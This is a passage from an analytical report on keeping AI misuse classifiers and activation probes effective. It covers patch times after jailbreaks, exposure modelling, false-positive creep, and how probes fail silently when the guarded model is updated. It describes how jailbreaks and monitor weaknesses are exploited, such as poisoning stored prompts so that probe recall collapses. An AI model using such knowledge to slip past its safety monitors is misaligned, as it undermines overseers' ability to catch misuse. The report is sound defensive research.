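4. They test it on more attacks of the same kind, on attacks of other kinds, and on harmless requests.

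The retrained classifier blocked far more attacks of both kinds, with a modest rise in refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic says the method helps less against unfamiliar kinds of attack.

Anthropic tested updating a classifier using about 16,000 prompts that people had written while attacking an earlier version. It split the prompts by date, trained on variations of the first half and tested on the second. The share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and testing took one to two hours.

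That is an impressive result, but the people who wrote the second half of the prompts were not attacking the new classifier, so they had no chance to notice that it blocked their usual methods and try something else. Some of them may also have been reusing techniques from the first half. The test shows that the method can fix a known weakness quickly, but not how long the classifier would remain effective against attackers who can react to the fix.

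Later systems automated more of the process. *DARWIN* (2026) pairs a program that continually generates new attacks with a classifier that trains on them. If the program finds a jailbreak before an attacker does, the exposure time could be zero. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content across nine test sets, but a classifier can also raise this rate by flagging more content overall, including safe content.

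After staff confirm a new threat found in live traffic, Sangfor's system uses language models to generate about 4,000 examples, half showing the threat and half harmless. A second stage checks these and keeps mainly those that the current classifier labels incorrectly or with low confidence. Engineers don't have to intervene unless the retrained classifier fails twice.

### How long do fixes actually take?

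Developers publish very little about how quickly they update classifiers after a new attack, and some of the figures they do publish are planned times. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's best-documented case, which the table lists alongside the other published times.

| Developer | Time | What it covers | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Often 1 to 10 days | Adjusting existing classifiers | Stated plan |
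| Anthropic, 2025 | Weeks to months | Developing a new kind of defence | Stated plan |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 1.5 to 3 hours | Training and testing, but not deployment | Measured in a trial |
| Sangfor, 2026 | 16 to 24 hours | Everything from confirming a threat to a retrained classifier | Measured in service |
| Anthropic, 2026 | At most 18 days | From a government order to the announcement of a new classifier | One real case |

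In Anthropic's trial, building the fix took less than three hours, but the company says deployment can take days. If deployment takes three days, halving the training time would hardly change how long the system stays exposed to the attack.

Sangfor's 16 hours consist of about 2 hours for staff to confirm the threat and collect examples, 5 to generate data, 3 to check it and 6 to train the classifier. An extra round of training, when needed, adds about 8 hours. The staff's previous method took 40 to 90 hours per threat. These times exclude the period before anyone noticed the threat, and Ming and colleagues say that discovery and release review now determine how quickly the classifier is updated. The system closed 14 of 15 threats in two months. The exception was an attack in a language that the data-generating models handled badly.

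The Fable 5 case began with a report from Amazon researchers, who had got the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. On June 12, 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government restricted foreigners' access to it. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It announced a new classifier 18 days later, on June 30, and restored access the next day. Some of those 18 days went into reviewing the evidence with the government, so training the classifier may have taken much less.

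Taking the model offline stopped people from using the jailbreak, but also from using the model for anything else. That was a lot to give up to stop this particular jailbreak, since Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. A suspension could easily be justified for a jailbreak that gave detailed help with a biological weapon.

Some fixes may take much longer. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from December 5, relays a security researcher's claim that a jailbreak the researcher described in July still works and that Anthropic doesn't answer emails about it. If so, the jailbreak has gone unfixed for more than four months. But this is one person's account, and the company might reasonably choose not to fix a jailbreak that doesn't produce anything dangerous.

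### How much of the time does some jailbreak work?

In May 2025, Anthropic predicted that highly effective public universal jailbreaks would be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". The public version of its report doesn't give the rate at which new jailbreaks appear or the average exposure time.

A simple model can show what the prediction requires. Suppose new public jailbreaks appear at random, at an average rate of λ a day, and each works for E days on average. The share of time when at least one works is then

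1 − e^(−λE).

| Average exposure time | Longest period at 1 day in 5: one new jailbreak every | At 1 day in 10: one new jailbreak every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4.5 days | 9.5 days |
| 5 days | 22 days | 47 days |
| 10 days | 45 days | 95 days |
| 30 days | 134 days | 285 days |

The columns give the shortest average gap between new jailbreaks at which the prediction would hold. If every fix took 10 days, for example, Anthropic could keep its exposure to one day in ten only if new jailbreaks appeared no more than about once every three months. If every fix took one day, they could appear ten times as often.

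How often a classifier must be updated depends heavily on how hard jailbreaks are to find. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four models against requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. If an attacker can find a new jailbreak that cheaply, blocking the previous one achieves little, however fast the developer does it.

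### Can frequent fixes backfire?

Attackers may learn from each fix what the new classifier blocks. Bursztein advised releasing several spam filter changes together to make this harder. Attackers also learn from visible blocks. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports Anthropic's view that hidden safeguards can target a narrower set of requests.

Anthropic replies that repeated fixes should make the system stronger, because training against one kind of jailbreak can also protect against kinds that weren't in the classifier's training data. This works sometimes, but not reliably. After five rounds of retraining for other threats, Sangfor's classifier still did badly on requests disguised in mathematical symbols.

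Even so, delaying a fix is probably worse when the jailbreak is severe and already public. A two-week delay gives attackers two more weeks to use it, while the benefit of hiding what changed is uncertain. For minor jailbreaks, Bursztein's approach of combining several fixes into one release makes more sense, since the operator loses little by waiting.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria to decide which are urgent: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort an attack requires, and how easily other people can obtain it. The company said it would begin deploying preliminary measures for the most severe class as soon as it confirmed their severity. It was also setting up a team to monitor key channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed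 a rating system in November modelled on the one used for software vulnerabilities (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

Frequent fixes can also increase false positives. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, the share of harmless advanced biology questions that the classifier blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The new Fable 5 classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests.

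Small increases can add up. Suppose each fix wrongly blocks another 0.01% of traffic, with no overlap in what the fixes block. After 15 fixes, about as many as Sangfor needed in two months, a refusal rate of 0.05% would rise to 0.20%.

Anthropic adds more harmless examples to the training data and narrows the classifier later, as it did with Fable 5's biology safeguards. But users waited about two months for that update.

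For a new subject such as gambling, Sangfor's system writes harmless requests that closely resemble the forbidden ones and adds them from the start, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block the whole subject. In tests on gambling requests, retraining raised recall from 43% to 99% and cut the false positive rate from 17.8% to 1.5%. For role-play, the false positive rate fell from 66.9% to 1.7%. A fix can therefore avoid increasing false positives on the kind of traffic it targets, but these tests don't show how many more it causes on other traffic.

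### Delaying the model instead

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay calling for slower AI development. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that the company had recently paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The classifiers had not met the standard that Anthropic thought more capable models required. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reports the pause.

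This decision was separate from the six-week delay in Johnson's headline. That delay applies to training the next model (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei said it would give the company time to improve security and alignment, and that no specific incident had prompted it.

The release pause suggests that Anthropic did not think it could rely on fixing its classifiers after launch. Even if a fix takes only a day, attackers can use the jailbreak until then, and they could do more with a more capable model. The public can't use a jailbreak on the new model until its general release. An email provider, by contrast, can't stop delivering mail for several weeks while it improves its filter.

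None of the three news reports gives a recall, false positive rate or patch time that the classifiers must reach before Anthropic ends the pause. When the next model comes out, outsiders will therefore find it hard to judge whether the classifiers have improved enough.

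## Does a new version of the language model require a new classifier?

When a company replaces its language model, a safety classifier can immediately become less accurate, even if users, attackers and the policy stay the same. Spam filtering has few similar cases. The closest is Google's new encoder for Gmail, but Google chose when to introduce it and retrained the classifier to work with it.

A new model's effect on a classifier depends on what the classifier takes as input. An activation probe uses the model's internal numbers, which may be completely different in a new model. An output classifier uses the model's responses, which may be longer or in a different style. An input classifier uses only what people write, so a new model affects it only by changing what they ask.

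### A collapse under simulated updates

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that companies must retrain their classifiers after every model update. They trained a classifier, a logistic regression much like a simple activation probe, to detect toxic comments from the activations of small Qwen language models. To imitate an update, they changed the activations, mostly by adding random noise, without retraining the classifier.

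The classifier's ROC-AUC fell from 85% to 50%. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. But the classifier's average confidence fell only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8.

A linear classifier can fail this way because its confidence depends only on how far a score is from the boundary. It computes

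s = w·z + b,

where z is the embedding, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The probability that the comment is toxic is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Suppose every toxic comment scores 2 and every harmless one −2. The classifier is always right, with 88% confidence. An update then adds 4 to half the scores in each group and subtracts 4 from the rest. Toxic comments now score 6 or −2, and harmless ones 2 or −6. Half the verdicts are wrong, but average confidence has risen to 94%.

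However, the simulated updates were much larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They say the classifier failed at a noise level of 0.02, which they equate with turning the embedding by about 1°. According to their formula, they scaled each embedding to length 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of its 896 numbers. The noise therefore has a total length of about

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60.

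Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about arctan(0.60), or 31°. A noise level of only about 0.0006 would turn it by 1°. AUC fell by less than 5% at noise levels below 0.01, or about 17°, so the classifier tolerated fairly large changes.

Sahoo and colleagues also tried adding the same small vector to every embedding. This should change every score by nearly the same amount and barely affect AUC, yet they report that AUC collapsed here too. Perhaps their code differs from the published formulas. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently and that they don't know how much embeddings drift in production.

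### Probes on real successive models

Real updates can turn activations just as far with little effect on AUC. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied each probe unchanged to two models developed from the same base, a chat model and a reasoning model. In the reasoning models, the activations for a prompt turned by roughly 16° to 38°. But across all eight successors, AUC on the main test set changed by only −1.1 to +2.7 percentage points. Real training probably moves the activations for similar prompts in similar ways, whereas random noise moves those for each prompt independently.

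*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found more failures. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save computing power, lowered a probe's AUC by at least 5 points in only 1.9% of tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Probes for personal information failed most often. Retraining recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the cases checked, so the new activations still contained the information the old probe could no longer use.

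The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement. Duan tested the same six layers for every probe, while Tsatsos chose layers where harmful and harmless prompts were easiest to separate.

A probe can also fail without a drop in AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model, then used the same probe and threshold on the new model. The table shows four updates from one released chat model to the next.

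| Update | False positive rate, new ÷ old | Recall, old → new | AUC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 97.8% → 97.3% |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 2.25 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 98.1% → 98.1% |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B | 1.03 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 97.9% → 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 97.8% → 97.7% |

After the Mistral update, the probe missed 63.5% of harmful prompts instead of 26.2%. Scores fell for both harmful and harmless prompts, so their order barely changed. An operator would have seen far fewer false alarms and could have mistaken this for an improvement. When Shire and Kim moved a probe from Mistral's base model to its first chat model, the false positive rate instead rose from 1.0% to 15.1%.

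A small update can matter too. After 25 steps of fine-tuning on one set of safety examples, the false positive rate in the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. Shire and Kim ran each kind of training only once, but an operator that adds safety training to a model should still retest its probes, even if the model's version number stays the same.

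### Resetting the threshold or retraining the probe

The operator can often correct the false positive rate without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and moving the threshold to the score that 1% of them reach. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average false positive rate within 2% of its target in all nine cases Shire and Kim tried. Retraining probes on the new models raised AUC by a median of only 0.2 points.

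The operator still has to check recall on labelled harmful prompts. On one dataset, recall fell from 40% before Mistral's change from base to chat model to 35% afterwards with the new threshold. The operator also has to protect the stored prompts from tampering. With 1,000 stored prompts, a 1% threshold is near the tenth-highest score, so ten high-scoring harmful prompts can raise the threshold above the score of every harmless one. When Shire and Kim inserted ten such prompts, the probes caught at most 1.7% of harmful requests.

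Duan proposes another repair that needs no labels. The operator runs the same prompts through both models, learns to convert the new model's activations into the old model's, and applies the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 failed probes, but Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half its lost AUC or reached 70%. When Shire and Kim fitted the conversion in one common way, the false positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases.

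If the company trains the new model from scratch, the old probe may not work at all. A probe with 4,096 weights can't process 5,120 activations. Even if the counts match, the activation at a given position can represent something different in the new model.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes a probe that can be moved between language models because it compares each message with several hundred fixed examples. The probe receives the angles between the message's activations and those of each example, so its input has the same length and order for every model. On one safety dataset, such probes had an AUC of 94.9% on the model they were trained on and 86.4% on a different one. A transferred probe could be a useful stopgap, but an operator with labelled prompts would do better to retrain.

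An existing classifier can fail if a new version of the language model accepts much longer prompts. Kramár and colleagues' simplest probe, trained on short prompts, missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, many of them hundreds of thousands of words long. Their main experiments used only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they don't show how well a probe transfers between Gemini versions.

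This probe averages over the whole prompt, so ordinary text can outweigh a short attack. If 500 tokens of an attack score 10 each and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each, the average is about −0.99. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens instead, and it missed only 3% of the long attacks.

### Classifiers that use text

An output classifier can process any model's responses, but it may do worse on some than on others. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that classifiers' accuracy varied considerably depending on which language model wrote the responses. Classifiers trained on responses from several models generalised better than those trained on responses from only one. The two groups of classifiers also differed in other ways, so the variety of their training responses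 may not fully explain the result.

Longer answers can also raise the false alarm rate. Suppose a classifier that scores each token as it arrives wrongly stops 0.1% of 1,000-token answers. If each further 1,000 tokens carries the same independent risk, the classifier will wrongly stop about 1% of 10,000-token answers. Before releasing a new model, the operator should therefore run old prompts and known jailbreaks through it and label a sample of its responses. Labels from the old model's responses can't be reused, because the new model may refuse a request that the old one answered, or vice versa.

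An input classifier gives a message the same score whichever language model it protects, so repeating an old test when a new model is released is pointless unless the policy has changed. The operator needs to label new traffic in the days after the release, when people start to use the model for things the old one couldn't do. The operator may also need to change the threshold, even if the error rates stay the same. If the new model can give much better help with a cyberattack, each missed request does more harm, so it makes sense to accept more false alarms.

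In Anthropic's self-assessment system, the guarded model is also the classifier, so the old error rates no longer apply after a release.

### When the classifier changes and the model doesn't

A hosted moderation service can change its classifier without its customers asking, as Lakera Guard probably did. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) describes a large change in Perspective API, which scores how toxic a text is. In February 2023, the researchers rescored a public set of prompts that the service had scored before September 2020. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell by 49%, from about 22,000 to 11,000. Without correct labels for the prompts, we can't tell whether the service had become worse at detecting toxic text or better at passing harmless text.

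OpenAI plans to upgrade the model behind its moderation service continuously, and warns that customers who set their own thresholds may need to recalibrate them. But OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* says that old thresholds should work "very similarly" with future models, because the scores are now calibrated. With calibrated scores, about 80% of the content that scores 0.8 should violate the policy.

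Calibration alone can't guarantee that a classifier will catch violations at a given threshold. If 1% of messages are violations, a classifier that gives every message a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but catches no violations at a threshold of 0.5. A good classifier with equally well-calibrated scores would catch most of them at that threshold.

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) suggests tying the published score to the false positive rate instead. For each release, the provider finds the raw score that, say, 0.1% of harmless samples reach, and always publishes it as the same number. A customer's threshold then keeps its false positive rate after an update if the customer's harmless messages resemble the provider's samples, though recall can still change.

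In the forum post *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, a customer who moved to OpenAI's newer moderation model reports that flags rose from about 10 a day to about 1,000. This is one person's account, and the customer had set thresholds for an older model whose scores were not calibrated the same way. Still, a short trial of both models on the same stored messages would have shown the difference before the switch.

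Customers should also record which version scored each message. Another forum post, *Choose the latest Moderation model*, shows that a request that didn't name a model went to an older one, text-moderation-007. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* lists a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. Asking for a dated version should prevent most surprises, at least until the provider retires it.

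A customer can catch the remaining changes by sending the same few thousand labelled messages to the service every week. If recall or the false positive rate changes by more than it varies between runs on the same day, the service has probably changed. This test can't detect changes in the customer's own traffic.

### What to do at a model release

| Classifier | Action when the guarded model changes |
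|---|---|
| Probe, new model trained from scratch | Retrain |
| Probe, new model developed from the old one | Retest and reset the threshold; retrain if recall is still too low |
| Output classifier | Retest on the new model's responses; retrain if it does worse |
| Input classifier | Keep it, but label a sample of new traffic after release |
| Self-assessment by the guarded model | Retest completely |
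| Hosted moderation service | Treat as an input or output classifier; also retest when the service changes |

Retraining a probe that screens prompts should be quick. The correct label of a stored prompt doesn't depend on the language model, so the operator only has to run its labelled prompts through the new model and refit the probe, which it can do before release. Retraining an output classifier takes longer because someone has to label the new model's responses first.
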